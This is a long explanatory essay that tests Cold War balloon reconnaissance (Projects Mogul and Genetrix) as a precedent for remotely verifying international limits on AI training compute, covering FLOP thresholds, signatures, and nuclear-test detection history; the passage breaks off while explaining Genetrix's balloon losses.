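# Cold War Spy Balloons as a Precedent for Verifying AI Training from a Distance

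## What a treaty on AI training would have to check, and the argument from the Cold War

In the 1940s and 1950s the United States sent up unmanned balloons to learn what was happening behind closed borders. Project Mogul listened for Soviet bomb tests from high in the atmosphere, and Project Genetrix carried cameras across the Soviet Union and China without their permission. Satellites later took over the photography, and some arms treaties came to depend on it. Researchers now propose treaties that would limit the training of the most capable AI systems. Each party to such a treaty would want to know whether the others were complying, as parties to arms treaties did in the Cold War. Observation from a distance could help again, but that depends on the physical features of AI training and on how much of the Cold War experience applies to it.

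### Training runs and how to measure them

The AI models behind today's chatbots and software agents are very large sets of numbers. A developer trains a model by repeatedly passing text, images or practice tasks through it, scoring the output and adjusting the numbers slightly. The computation that produces or improves a model this way is called a training run, and a frontier training run is one of the largest of its day. Running the finished model to answer requests or do tasks is called inference. Training and inference can use the same chips in the same building, which makes them harder to tell apart.

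The chips are AI accelerators, designed to do huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions at once. For a frontier run, the developer needs many thousands of them, a fast network that lets them work on one model together, a steady supply of electricity, and cooling equipment, since nearly all of that electricity becomes heat. Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent, which is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used accelerator. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how states could enforce AI agreements, puts the power draw of a facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents at about 10 megawatts, or one kilowatt each. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the same capacity draws less power in a newer facility.

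The size of a training run is a count of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. The speed of a machine is a different quantity, operations per second, written FLOP/s. Total and speed are related as distance is to velocity:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed of one chip × share of that peak actually achieved × seconds

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format common in training. If a large run achieves 40 percent of that, ten thousand H100s perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 29 days. The most powerful systems of 2024 took approximately that much computation to train, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024). The largest runs have grown since.

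### Where the proposals draw the line

A compute threshold is the amount of computation above which a treaty would forbid or regulate a training run. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and for ways to verify them. Four, all published in 2025, specify a threshold: *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by Scher and colleagues, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre. The other four focus on verification and don't specify a threshold.

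The last column of the table applies the arithmetic above, with the same 40 percent assumption, to a violator willing to wait 100 days.

| Proposal | Forbidden above | Licensed or monitored above | Forbidden processing speed | Facility that reaches the forbidden total in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | none given | about 300 H100-equivalents, 0.3 megawatts |
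| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | none given | none given | about 3,000 H100-equivalents, 3 megawatts |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | about 300,000 H100-equivalents, 300 megawatts |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | about 300,000 H100-equivalents, 300 megawatts |

A ban at 10²⁷ FLOP would have allowed runs a hundred times larger than the biggest of 2024. A ban at 10²⁴ would have outlawed even runs a tenth the size of that year's biggest, so states would have to stop work that companies already know how to do. The smallest facility an outside observer would need to find is also a thousand times smaller under the lower limit. The strictest proposal, from Scher and colleagues, would forbid post-training (further training of an existing model) above 10²³ FLOP and begin monitoring at 16 H100s, which fit in two ordinary AI servers.

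A limit on total FLOP alone can be evaded with patience, because even a small cluster can eventually reach any total. A limit on speed helps by making this take longer. A machine running continuously at 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, the most that Miotti and colleagues would allow, would need more than three years to reach their ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP.

All of these numbers would also change over time. Better algorithms achieve the same capability with less computation, so Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a treaty aimed at dangerous capabilities would have to keep lowering its threshold. A monitoring method that works at today's threshold may not work at a lower one.

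### The state of negotiations

No treaty limits AI training, and news reports from November 2026 describe no negotiation toward one. The United States and China have a dialogue on AI, but its agenda is to exchange methods for testing models before release and to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. They are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

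Some of the resistance to going further has nothing to do with verification. In September, Trump rejected a slowdown on the ground that America must stay ahead of China, according to *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026). But the same article reports that the executive who had proposed the slowdown conceded that a verifiable limit between the two countries might not be achievable. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes limiting the dialogue to exchanges of technical practice and avoiding anything like an arms control deal. A workable way to verify a limit would not settle this dispute, but it would remove one reason for not attempting one.

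### Two ways to break the treaty

Wasil and colleagues separate two violations. One is a forbidden training run in a data center whose location and owner are known, where a verifier has to find out what the chips are computing. The other is an undeclared data center, one that a state has hidden despite the treaty's requirement to report it, so a verifier has to find out whether it exists and where. Koopmanschap and Barten add the supply of chips as a separate problem, since a state cannot fill a secret data center if every new AI chip is tracked from the factory to a monitored site. Chips made before the treaty would still have to be found.

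The two violations also differ in how long they take. Wasil and colleagues say verification should give reliable warning before the violator has gained a meaningful advantage. Building a large data center takes many months, so an observer who misses it in one month's photographs may catch it in the next. But a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP on 10,000 H100-equivalents takes about three days. Clouds could block a satellite's view for most of that time, and there might be nothing left to see afterwards.

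### Seeing, recognizing and verifying

Remote monitoring means observing an activity from outside the territory or building where it happens, without the operator's help. It relies on signatures, which are physical effects of the activity that an outsider can measure, such as sound, airborne debris, heat, or the shape of a building.

A sensor can be excellent at detection, which is noticing that something is there, but poor at identification, which is working out what it is. For example, an infrared sensor might detect a building that gives off several megawatts of heat day and night, but detecting the heat does not establish whether the building is an AI data center or a cryptocurrency mine.

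Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping a specific treaty obligation, which takes more than identifying a facility. An analyst might be certain that a building is an AI data center and still not know whether the party is complying, because the treaty may permit the data center and forbid only certain uses of it.

Verification in this sense differs from intelligence gathering, even when both use the same instrument. An intelligence service collects whatever may be useful about a rival, and can accept findings that are only probable. A verifier checks compliance with a specific rule, and needs evidence strong enough to support an accusation, often in front of governments that would prefer not to believe it. The two activities can support each other. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes how international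 nuclear inspectors receive voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies and then investigate the suspect site themselves. The balloons, however, only gathered intelligence. No treaty limited Soviet bomb tests or Soviet bases when they flew, so there was no Soviet obligation to verify.

In arms control, "national technical means" are a state's own remote sensors, such as satellites, used to check that others keep a treaty. Wasil and colleagues use the term more broadly, for every method that works without the suspected state's approval, including whistleblowers, customs records and financial intelligence. Those sources could matter a good deal for AI, but their success would not be evidence that remote sensing works.

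### From nuclear treaties to AI treaties

Baker makes the fullest case for learning from arms control, drawing on three kinds of nuclear agreement: treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, treaties limiting American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and bans on nuclear tests. For each kind, the strongest widely used verification system has no known major failure. This record is encouraging but thin, because those systems faced at most a few known attempts at serious cheating, and any unnoticed violation would be missing from it.

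Earlier, weaker verification systems did fail. Inspections under the nonproliferation regime at first concentrated on the nuclear facilities that states had declared, and they repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to a nuclear weapon while inspectors were visiting the country, and governments then greatly strengthened the rules. An AI treaty that covered only declared data centers would have the same weakness as those early inspections.

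Baker concludes that, with substantial preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying an AI treaty would be no worse than those that nuclear negotiators managed. States worried about secrecy have already disclosed where their nuclear plants are, and the two superpowers even disclosed the locations of their weapon bases, so it is conceivable that states would do the same for data centers. Baker also sees a weakness in the comparison, which is that governments may accept less cost and intrusion for AI because it ranked low among their security concerns in 2023.

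This argument offers little evidence about how much an observer could learn from outside, because the AI treaty Baker has in mind relies on mechanisms built into the chips and on inspectors to confirm that nobody has tampered with them. Baker's proposal for AI includes nothing like the nuclear system closest to Project Mogul, the test-ban network of about 300 stations that pick up acoustic waves and airborne particles from explosions.

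Wasil and colleagues come closer to remote monitoring by suggesting that satellites could find undeclared data centers from their cooling equipment and heat. They offer two precedents. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses satellite images to evaluate what states have told it and to plan inspections. The Open Nuclear Network, a non-governmental group, used commercial images to reveal new tunneling and drilling at China's Lop Nur test site. Both are good evidence that outsiders can monitor a known site but weaker evidence that they can find an undeclared one, because Lop Nur was already a famous test site and the agency's checks begin from a state's own account.

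Nobody appears to have argued in print from the balloons to AI, so the argument has to be reconstructed. The balloons are worth the trouble because they are an unusually pure case of observation from a distance. They carried no crew and were sent without consent to find things a closed state wanted to keep secret.

### The argument in six premises

1. Unmanned platforms gave reliable knowledge of closed activity without the consent of the state that carried it out.
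2. They could do this because the activity had a signature that its owner could not suppress.
3. States came to accept such observation as a basis for treaties.
4. AI training has a comparable signature.
5. That signature separates forbidden activity from permitted activity.
6. Hiding the signature is too hard or too costly for a state that wants to cheat.

If all six premises hold, remote monitoring could verify a treaty on AI training. The first three are claims about history. They may hold for one balloon program and not the other, because Mogul was built to detect an event and Genetrix to photograph places. A training run resembles the event and a data center resembles the place, so success with one kind of target would be little evidence of success with the other. The third premise also requires an inference from satellites to balloons. Treaties came to rely on satellites, but a state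 can tolerate a satellite overhead without accepting a balloon in its airspace.

The remaining premises are not equally hard to satisfy for the two violations. For an undeclared data center, the treaty's list of declared sites largely satisfies premise 5, because a large AI data center missing from the list is a violation whatever its chips are doing. Premise 6 is harder to satisfy, because the owner has a strong reason to hide the building. For a forbidden training run in a known data center, premise 5 is the harder one. The building is in plain view, but an observer can detect the violation only if something measurable from outside changes when the chips switch from a permitted computation to a forbidden one.

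R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* denies premise 5. It holds that a compliant AI research program looks the same as one that violates a treaty, and that "There is no equivalent of naval tonnage in the AI domain", a reference to the treaties between the world wars that limited fleets by the displacement of their ships. Its objection that a model's parameter count, the quantity of numbers in it, is a poor guide to capability doesn't apply to the actual proposals, which count FLOP, at least a definite quantity that a treaty can name. But a foreign naval attaché could make a fair estimate of a battleship's tonnage by looking at it in harbor, and no one can estimate the FLOP of a training run in the same way by looking at the outside of a building.

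## Project Mogul: listening for Soviet bomb tests from balloons

Project Mogul was the earlier of the two balloon programs. The U.S. Army Air Forces wanted to detect the first Soviet atomic bomb test, wherever in the Soviet Union it took place. They planned to hang microphones from balloons high in the atmosphere, thousands of kilometers away, and listen for the blast. Success would have been strong evidence for the first two premises, because the microphones needed neither a crew nor Soviet consent, and an atomic explosion in the open air cannot be made quiet.

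### Why a distant explosion might be audible

The speed of sound in air depends mainly on temperature. In meters per second, it is about 20 times the square root of the absolute temperature T, which physicists count in kelvins from absolute zero:

speed of sound ≈ 20 × √T

At ground level on a mild day, the air temperature T is about 288 kelvins (15 °C) and sound travels at about 339 meters per second. The air cools with height to about 217 kelvins (−56 °C) between roughly 10 and 20 kilometers up, which slows sound to 295 meters per second. Above that, the air warms again because ozone absorbs sunlight. Near 50 kilometers it reaches about 270 kelvins, and sound travels at about 329 meters per second.

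Sound travels more slowly in the cold layer than in the warmer air above and below it. When a sound wave climbs out of the layer, its upper edge enters warmer air first and gets ahead of its lower edge, which tips the wave back down. When the wave sinks below the layer, its lower edge gets ahead and tips it back up. The wave weaves along the cold layer, which physicists call a sound channel.

A sound wave that starts in the middle of the layer, at an angle θ to the horizontal, turns back at the height where the speed of sound reaches 295 ÷ cos θ meters per second. The speed peaks at 329 meters per second in the warm air above, so only waves within about 26 degrees of horizontal turn back, and the rest escape. The trapped waves can spread only sideways, so their intensity falls roughly in inverse proportion to distance, rather than to the square of the distance as in uniform air. Between 10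 and 1,000 kilometers from the source, it falls by a factor of about 100 instead of 10,000.

At 300 meters per second, the sound takes about an hour and three quarters to travel 1,900 kilometers (1,900,000 ÷ 300 ≈ 6,300 seconds).

A bomb tested on a tower explodes in the warm air near the ground, where sound travels faster than it does even at 50 kilometers. By the same rule, sound from the ground enters the cold layer at 30 degrees or more, too steeply for the warm air above to bend it back down by temperature alone. A wind at that height can help bend it back by adding to the sound's speed if it blows along the sound's path. Reception therefore depends on the season and on where the listener is.

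### From the ocean to the upper air

Maurice Ewing, a geophysicist at Columbia University and the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, had studied sound channels in the ocean. Sound slows with depth as the water gets colder, then speeds up as the pressure rises, so the ocean also has a layer where sound travels slowest. Ewing and Worzel (1945), in *Long range sound transmission*, describe exploding four pounds of TNT about 4,000 feet down and say such a signal could probably be heard 10,000 miles away. The signal was easy to identify and ended so abruptly that a listener could time its arrival to within a twentieth of a second.

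In the fall of 1945, Ewing took the idea to General Carl Spaatz of the Army Air Forces. If the upper atmosphere had a similar channel, it might carry the sound of Soviet nuclear explosions, and of ballistic missiles in flight, to distant microphones. This account comes from McAndrew's *Report on Project Mogul*, the Air Force's own history of the program. The Army Air Forces approved the project, and research began early in 1946. Weaver and McAndrew connect the project with the postwar priorities of General Henry Arnold, who wanted to keep civilian scientists working with the military and to guard the country against a surprise attack.

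Charles Moore, who became the project's balloon engineer, recalled in a statement printed in *The Roswell Report* that the idea grew out of a study of Krakatoa, the volcano whose 1883 eruption sent pressure waves around the earth several times. The geophysicist Albert Crary tried to detect similar waves from a bomb during the Crossroads nuclear tests at Bikini in July 1946. He waited with instruments on Ascension Island in the South Atlantic, almost exactly on the opposite side of the globe from Bikini, where the waves should converge again, but Moore said he "didn't get anything".

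### Building a balloon that stays level

Mogul needed an expendable microphone sensitive to very low frequencies, a radio transmitter to send its signal to a receiver on the ground or in an aircraft, and a balloon that could keep both at the right height for a long time. Watson Laboratories, an Army Air Forces research center in Red Bank, New Jersey, ran the project. Columbia University had the contract for the acoustic equipment, and New York University developed the balloons and a system for radioing data down from them.

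Project Mogul was a large effort for its day, with top priority, the use of bombers, transport aircraft and two oceangoing ships, and at one point more than 100 staff besides the contractors. It was also secret enough that many participants knew only their own part, and Moore did not learn the name Mogul until 1992. The New York University group published unclassified reports on its "research" flights but left out the "service" flights, which carried the classified equipment.

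Keeping the balloon at a steady height turned out to be hard. A balloon's lift equals the weight of the air it displaces. An ordinary weather balloon is made of stretchy rubber, and as it climbs, its gas expands at about the same rate as the surrounding air thins. It keeps displacing nearly the same weight of air, so it never naturally settles at one height. With slightly too much lift it rises until it bursts, and with slightly too little it sinks to the ground.

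The engineers first tried to correct this with devices. A New York University report of 1949 by James Smith, reprinted in *The Roswell Report*, describes a flight on June 5, 1947 that used 28 small rubber balloons strung along a line about 600 feet long. At 35,000 feet a mechanism cut three of them loose to stop the climb, but the sun had warmed the gas and the string kept rising well past the intended height. On July 2 another cluster began to sink and dropped lead shot to recover. It dropped too much, climbed until some of the balloons burst, and came down. Smith concluded that no simple control would keep stretchy balloons at one level.

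Polyethylene, a thin plastic that hardly stretches, solved most of the problem. A plastic balloon has a maximum volume. Once it is full, climbing further into thinner air reduces its lift, so it settles at the height where lift and weight balance. It still leaks gas, and it loses lift at sunset when the gas cools, so it has to drop ballast slowly to stay up. The first large plastic balloon, launched on July 5, 1947, floated for at least four hours, though at about 9,000 feet. Another, launched that September, drifted more than 500 miles from New Mexico to Kansas.

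Staying in touch with a drifting balloon was also difficult. On seven of eleven flights in November and December 1947, the ground station lost the pressure signal while the balloon was still climbing. In February 1948 aircraft could pick up a balloon's transmitter from at least 150 miles away, and a change of frequency later extended this to more than 400. But a permanent watch would still have needed a succession of balloons, each with a receiver within a few hundred miles, and nobody could steer them. The winds did not always match the forecasts. In July 1947 one balloon followed a shallow air current that only one of four nearby weather stations had detected.

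### Trials with real explosions

On April 18, 1947, the British blew up 5,000 tons of TNT on the German island of Helgoland, and the team tried to detect the explosion with a balloon launched from Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, about 6,000 kilometers away. McAndrew describes the flight as an attempt to obtain acoustic data and lists the balloon's landing site as unknown.

Unfavorable winds and commercial air traffic made the East Coast a poor place to launch balloons, so the work moved to Alamogordo, New Mexico, that summer. There the scientists could also listen to V-2 rockets taking off from the nearby White Sands range. They set off explosives on the ground as test sounds and sent some TNT up on balloons to imitate bursts in the air. The purpose-built microphones had not yet arrived, so the first flights carried a sonobuoy, a device the military normally dropped into the sea to listen for submarines.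 Officers at Roswell Army Air Field announced debris from one of these flights, almost certainly the one launched on June 4, as a "flying disc".

In September 1947 the project still needed to know the speed of sound in the upper atmosphere of the far north, which sound from a Soviet test would probably have had to cross. Watson Laboratories asked for permission to measure it by setting off explosions in Alaska. In its letter, also in *The Roswell Report*, the laboratory called this information vital to the project and said that, as far as anyone knew, nobody had done such work before.

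The Air Force held a full rehearsal in April and May 1948 during Sandstone, a series of three U.S. nuclear tests at Eniwetok Atoll in the Pacific. It tried every method of long-range detection it could assemble. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Report of Operation Fitzwilliam Vol 1* (1948), the plan placed balloon stations 400 and 1,000 miles from the explosions to compare the pressure waves at 50,000 feet with those on the ground. Other teams ran ground microphones, seismographs, radiation counters, and aircraft that carried filter paper to trap radioactive dust.

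| Method | Reach at Sandstone | What a positive result established |
|---|---|---|
| Microphones | 1,000 to 1,700 miles | A large release of energy |
| Seismographs | Within 500 miles | A shock, which could be an earthquake |
| Radiation counters on the ground | About 600 miles | More radioactivity than the natural background |
| Filter paper on aircraft | Long range, for all three explosions | Fission products, the fragments of split atoms |

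The report's summary gives a single range for all the acoustic instruments, without separating out the balloons' contribution. The report's conclusions were that nobody could estimate how reliable acoustic detection would be until scientists understood much better how sound moves through the upper atmosphere, and that only laboratory analysis of collected debris could give "unquestioned proof" of an atomic explosion.

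### The end of Mogul

By December 1948 the Air Force had serious doubts about Mogul's cost, security and practicality, and it later disbanded the project. McAndrew writes that the underlying principle was sound but that Mogul as first conceived "was never put into operational use". Mogul detected no Soviet test. Only its by-products, such as the constant-level balloon and much research on the upper atmosphere, support the popular accounts that call it a success.

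Acoustic detection as a whole also lost favor. *The Detection of Joe 1* (Northrup and Rock, 1966), a once-secret account by two scientists from the Air Force's detection program, describes a long fight over the program's budget. A committee chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer held that sound showed too little promise at long range, and was too ambiguous compared with debris, to deserve more effort. The program's budget request shrank from an initial $30 million to $12 million and then to $6 million.

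Measurements from the ground partly justified this pessimism. Olmsted and Nowak (1954), in *Detection of Airborne Low-Frequency Sound from Nuclear Explosions*, call the results from Crossroads and Sandstone "discouraging" because the greatest distance of positive detection was 1,900 kilometers. That is within the range the Air Force reported in 1948 but well short of its upper end of about 2,700 kilometers, perhaps because Olmsted and Nowak had a stricter standard for detection. A network listening from outside the Soviet Union needed a range of about 4,000 kilometers. Better equipment and techniques raised the distance to 4,500 kilometers at the Greenhouse tests in 1951, too late for the first Soviet bomb.

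In 1953 Olmsted and Nowak's teams listened for eleven explosions in Nevada from 15 stations as far away as Greenland, Germany and Japan. They detected nine of the explosions from at least 4,375 kilometers away, and one of them in Kyoto, 9,100 kilometers away. The microphones stood on the ground, each with pipes or hoses that averaged the pressure over a wider area to reduce wind noise. So even without balloons, sound detection could eventually do much of what Ewing had hoped.

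The same measurements show its limits. The other two explosions were small, and no station detected either of them beyond 1,350 kilometers. Olmsted and Nowak concluded that detecting explosions of that size at useful distances would require considerably better equipment. At 3,000 to 5,000 kilometers, the larger explosions typically changed the air pressure by a few millionths of an atmosphere, which was less than the background noise at some stations on a windy day. Signals also varied with the season, as the physics of the channel suggests. When high-altitude winds over North America reversed in spring, signals to the east of Nevada became slower and weaker, while those to the west improved.

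A group of microphones could also estimate the direction of a sound from the slightly different times at which the wave reached each one. The average error was 3.2 degrees, which would misplace a source 4,000 kilometers away by about 200 kilometers to one side. Timing was also uncertain because the signals' speed varied. The average over long distances was 301 meters per second, but individual signals ranged from 262 to 325, so a signal could take anywhere from 97 minutes to two hours to travel 1,900 kilometers.

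The atmosphere partly matched the ocean's ability to carry sound over long distances, but identifying the source was a more serious problem. A survey titled *Atmospheric Sound Propagation* lists volcanoes, tornadoes, earthquakes, ocean waves and the aurora among the natural sources of very low-frequency sound, along with waves of unknown origin that seem to come from particular places, one of them in Argentina. Ewing's signals in the ocean had been easy to recognize and had ended abruptly. Olmsted and Nowak saw an abrupt ending in one recording of a Nevada test and remarked that this was rare in the atmosphere. They found no definite pattern of frequencies, and the same explosion looked quite different at different stations.

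### How the United States found the first Soviet test

In April 1947, the month of the Helgoland flight, Lewis Strauss of the new Atomic Energy Commission asked James Forrestal whether the military had any means of detecting a Soviet test from a distance. *Detecting the Soviet Bomb* (Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford, 1996) reports that the answer was no. Mogul had existed for a year by then, so either it was too secret to mention or nobody considered it a means of detection. That September the Army's chief of staff, Dwight Eisenhower, gave the Air Forces responsibility for detecting atomic explosions anywhere in the world. By the spring of 1949 an interim network was operating routinely, relying mainly on weather aircraft that collected dust.

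The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949 at Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan. Burr (2009), who assembled the declassified records, reports that on September 3 a WB-29, a bomber converted for weather reconnaissance, flew a routine mission from Japan to Alaska with filter paper mounted in the airstream. When it landed, technicians found that the paper was radioactive.

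The reading was 85 counts per minute on a paper exposed for three hours at 18,000 feet. Northrup and Rock explain that the threshold for an alert had recently fallen from 100 counts to 50, so this reading would not have triggered an alert under the old threshold. A second paper from the same flight gave 153.

This was the network's 112th alert. Burr attributes the previous 111 to natural events such as earthquakes, so an alert by itself was very weak evidence of a bomb. The staff also had reason for doubt because a chart left in their data center from a briefing the day before gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a first Soviet test.

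The alarm was sensitive but unreliable, so they collected more evidence. Over the next two weeks, 92 special flights, reaching from Guam to the North Pole and from California to the British Isles, brought back more than 500 radioactive samples. The Americans warned the British that the cloud was about to pass north of Scotland, and British aircraft sampled it as well. The U.S. Navy had been collecting rainwater in Alaska and Washington since April and found debris in that too. Meanwhile, the program nearly lost its funding. A review panel had recommended cuts, and by September 16 a defense research board had ordered a stop to spending on the program. Program officials had to persuade the board's chairman to reverse the order.

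Chemists then worked out what the debris was. An exploding bomb splits atoms of uranium or plutonium into a mixture of radioactive fragments. Each kind of fragment decays at its own rate, so the proportions in the mixture change in a predictable way and work as a clock. Suppose that an explosion makes two products in a known ratio R₀, and that a chemist later measures the ratio R:

time since the explosion = ln(R₀ ÷ R) ÷ (λ₁ − λ₂)

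Here λ is the decay rate of each product, equal to 0.693 divided by its half-life, and product 1 decays faster. If the half-lives are 3 days and 13 days, the ratio halves about every four days. If the ratio has fallen to a quarter of its original value, the explosion happened about eight days earlier. If products with very different half-lives give the same date, they probably came from a single explosion rather than a reactor, which makes its fragments over weeks or months.

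The mixture also depends on the fuel, because plutonium produces much more of some fragments, such as silver-111, than uranium does. The Air Force's analysts concluded that the bomb had a plutonium core with uranium around it and that it had exploded between August 27 and 30. Tracerlab, a private American contractor, did most of the analysis. The Los Alamos laboratory, which had built the American bomb, independently examined a sample and agreed that the fragments were probably no more than a month old. Plutonium from the rainwater later confirmed that the source was an explosion and not a reactor accident.

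The debris gave much less information about where the explosion had happened. Meteorologists traced the radioactive air backward along the winds, but could place its origin only somewhere in Asia between the 35th and 170th meridians east, a span that includes most of the Soviet Union. A panel that included Oppenheimer reviewed the evidence and accepted that it pointed to a bomb. On September 20 the CIA repeated its estimate of mid-1953 for the first Soviet bomb, and on September 23 President Truman announced that an atomic explosion had occurred in the Soviet Union.

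Sound was the last method to produce evidence of the explosion. A first search of records from the Army's network of ground microphones found nothing. After the announcement, a minute re-examination found weak signals at two stations, which pointed to Semipalatinsk and a yield equivalent to about 20,000 tons of TNT. Burr reports that American intelligence could apparently fix the place to within 100 miles and the time to within 10 minutes. These figures are consistent, since sound travels about 110 miles in 10 minutes.

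### What sound and debris could each establish

In 1949 the most important question was whether the Soviet Union had the bomb, and radioactive debris showed that it did. Practically nothing except a nuclear explosion produces fission fragments that are all the same recent age, so a laboratory could rule out the innocent explanations one by one. But debris took days to arrive, depended on the wind, and gave only a vague location. Sound gave a much better estimate of an explosion's place, time and size, but could not show that it was nuclear.

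The order in which the evidence arrived also mattered. Olmsted and Nowak note that an analyst can usually pick out a signal no stronger than the background noise if the approximate arrival time is known. Analysts always had that information in their trials, because the explosions were American. In 1949 the analysts needed the debris to narrow their search to a few days of recordings. Without it, they would probably have missed the two faint signals. A working Mogul balloon might have picked up a stronger signal, but its operators would still have had to distinguish a bomb from many natural rumbles.

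This makes premise 2 fairly strong for debris and weaker for sound. The Soviet government could not retrieve a radioactive cloud once it had crossed the border. However, it had not tried to hide the debris, because it did not know that the Americans had a system for finding it, so the episode is little evidence of how well the method would work against a state that was trying to evade it. A state could also change the signature by changing the activity. For example, a bomb exploded deep underground leaves most of its debris there, which later became a central difficulty for test-ban treaties. Sound detection could fail even without deliberate evasion, because the explosion was small, the listening station was windy or the season was wrong.

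Premise 1 holds for observation without consent, but Mogul's balloons don't support it. The successful instruments were filters on crewed aircraft and rainwater tanks and microphones on the ground. The aircraft crews changed the filter paper by hand every three hours without knowing what it was for. All these instruments worked from outside Soviet territory because the wind and the air carried the evidence out. Evidence that an unmanned balloon could do the job has to come from Project Genetrix, which sent balloons over Soviet territory.

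## Project Genetrix: photographing the Soviet Union and China without permission

Project Genetrix sent instruments over Soviet territory, whereas Mogul's microphones were meant to detect sound from outside it. In January and February 1956, the U.S. Air Force released more than 500 balloons with cameras from Western Europe and Turkey, let the wind carry them over Eastern Europe, the Soviet Union and China, and tried to recover the film on the far side. The targets were places rather than events, and the states below had not consented to the flights. Genetrix therefore tests premise 1 much more directly than Mogul did.

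The Air Force turned to balloons because it had few other ways to see the Soviet interior. *The Central Intelligence Agency and Overhead Reconnaissance*, an internal CIA history (Pedlow and Welzenbach, 1992), describes how the Soviet Union kept its bombers, missiles and nuclear plants out of foreign sight. Captured German wartime photographs were going out of date, and returning prisoners of war could describe only fragments. American aircraft could photograph the edges of the country, but in 1950 Soviet fighters began to attack any aircraft that came near the border. Balloons carried no crew, so no one would die if one was lost.

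The RAND Corporation, a research organization working for the Air Force, designed the project. By mid-1954 the Air Force had launched over 500 balloons in a test program called Moby Dick, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the origins of Genetrix. In March 1955 the Air Force gave the mission to Strategic Air Command, its long-range bomber force. The State Department's *Circular Airgram From the Department of State to Certain Diplomatic Missions*, sent to ambassadors in confidence, describes a plan for about 2,700 balloons, with 2,500 carrying cameras and 200 intercepting electronic signals. The electronic equipment wasn't ready in time, so every balloon that flew carried a camera.

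### How the system worked

Between November and May, the winds over the region blow from west to east at all the heights a balloon might reach. Strategic Air Command set up five launch sites to use these winds: Gardermoen in Norway, Evanton in Scotland, Giebelstadt and Oberpfaffenhofen in West Germany, and Adana in Turkey. It expected a crossing to take seven to ten days, but the balloons that succeeded were usually faster, taking two or three days from Turkey and about four to nine from Germany.

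Each balloon was a bag of polyethylene two thousandths of an inch thick, the material that had kept Mogul's balloons at a steady altitude. It floated at an average of 45,800 feet. StratoCat, a website on the history of high-altitude ballooning, describes the insulated box that hung under it, which was a little under five feet long. The box held a camera with enough film for about 500 pictures and two lenses pointing to opposite sides, which covered the ground for 50 miles on either side of the balloon's path. A light sensor switched the camera on in daylight and off in the dark. Nobody could steer the balloon, so a second, smaller camera recorded the altitude, the compass bearing and a wide view of the ground to help analysts work out afterwards where it had been.

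The scale of an aerial photograph is roughly the focal length of the lens divided by the height:

scale ≈ 0.5 feet ÷ 45,800 feet ≈ 1 ÷ 92,000

A 100-meter-long building almost directly below the camera would be about a millimeter long on the film, and one near the horizon would be much smaller. Analysts could notice a large industrial complex at this scale, but not see much of what its workers were doing.

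A timer turned on a radio beacon once the balloon was expected to have left hostile territory. Stations around the Pacific took bearings on the signal, and a C-119 transport aircraft flew out to meet the balloon. The crew sent a coded radio command that cut the camera loose, then tried to snag it with hooks on a trailing cable as it came down by parachute. They started at 5,000 meters and had time for about five attempts before it hit the water, according to *Spa ballonger under kalla kriget* (2009), an article in the Swedish magazine TIFF. If they missed, a mast with a hook rose from its floating capsule so an aircraft could try again. American spy satellites later returned their film in much the same way.

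According to StratoCat's list of flights, only 16 payloads were caught in mid-air. The others came down on land or in the sea, and Japanese fishing crews, police officers and, in one case, children found many of them.

### How most of the balloons disappeared

President Eisenhower approved the flights on December 27, 1955, and they began on January 10. The first day went well. Of the eight balloons launched from Adana, one burst on the way up and one drifted off course. Six entered Soviet territory, and five of those reached the Pacific about three days later. Aircraft caught three of the payloads, a Japanese fishing boat picked up a fourth, and the fifth was lost at sea east of Japan.

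The rest of the program went much worse. StratoCat gives the fate of most of the roughly 516 balloons, and a tally of its entries produces these approximate shares:

| What happened to the balloon | Share of launches |
|---|---|
| Burst, leaked, failed at launch or strayed off course | 26% |
| Entered the target area and never reached the recovery zone | 56% |
| Reached the recovery zone, but nobody found the payload | 4% |
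| Payload recovered | 9% |
| Fate unknown because pages of the records are missing | 5% |

Before the launches, the Air Force predicted that 75 percent of the balloons would cross the Soviet Union and that it would recover 40 percent, or slightly more than half of those that crossed, according to The Space Review's *The truth is up there*. Only about 13 percent made the crossing, which was the project's main failure. Catching the cameras over the ocean worked better than planned, and the Air Force recovered about two thirds of the payloads that made it across.

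About 285 Genetrix balloons went up between January 10 and January 25, and 42 of them eventually yielded a payload. Only two of the about 230 launched after that did. The Air Force released balloons at the highest rate when almost none were getting through. It had raised its daily limit from 10 balloons to 20 on January 17, then to 30 and finally to 40 before the end of the month.

The Air Force's final report, in Strategic Air Command's *SAC Historical Study 62 History of 1st Air Division*, attributes most of these losses to "an exceptionally effective defense" by the Soviet Union. According to the report, the wind could explain only a few losses, because the missing balloons had often left at nearly the same time as balloons that arrived. Dead transmitters, slow leaks and faulty ballast could explain some more, but not so many, and none of these faults would suddenly become common after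 two weeks.

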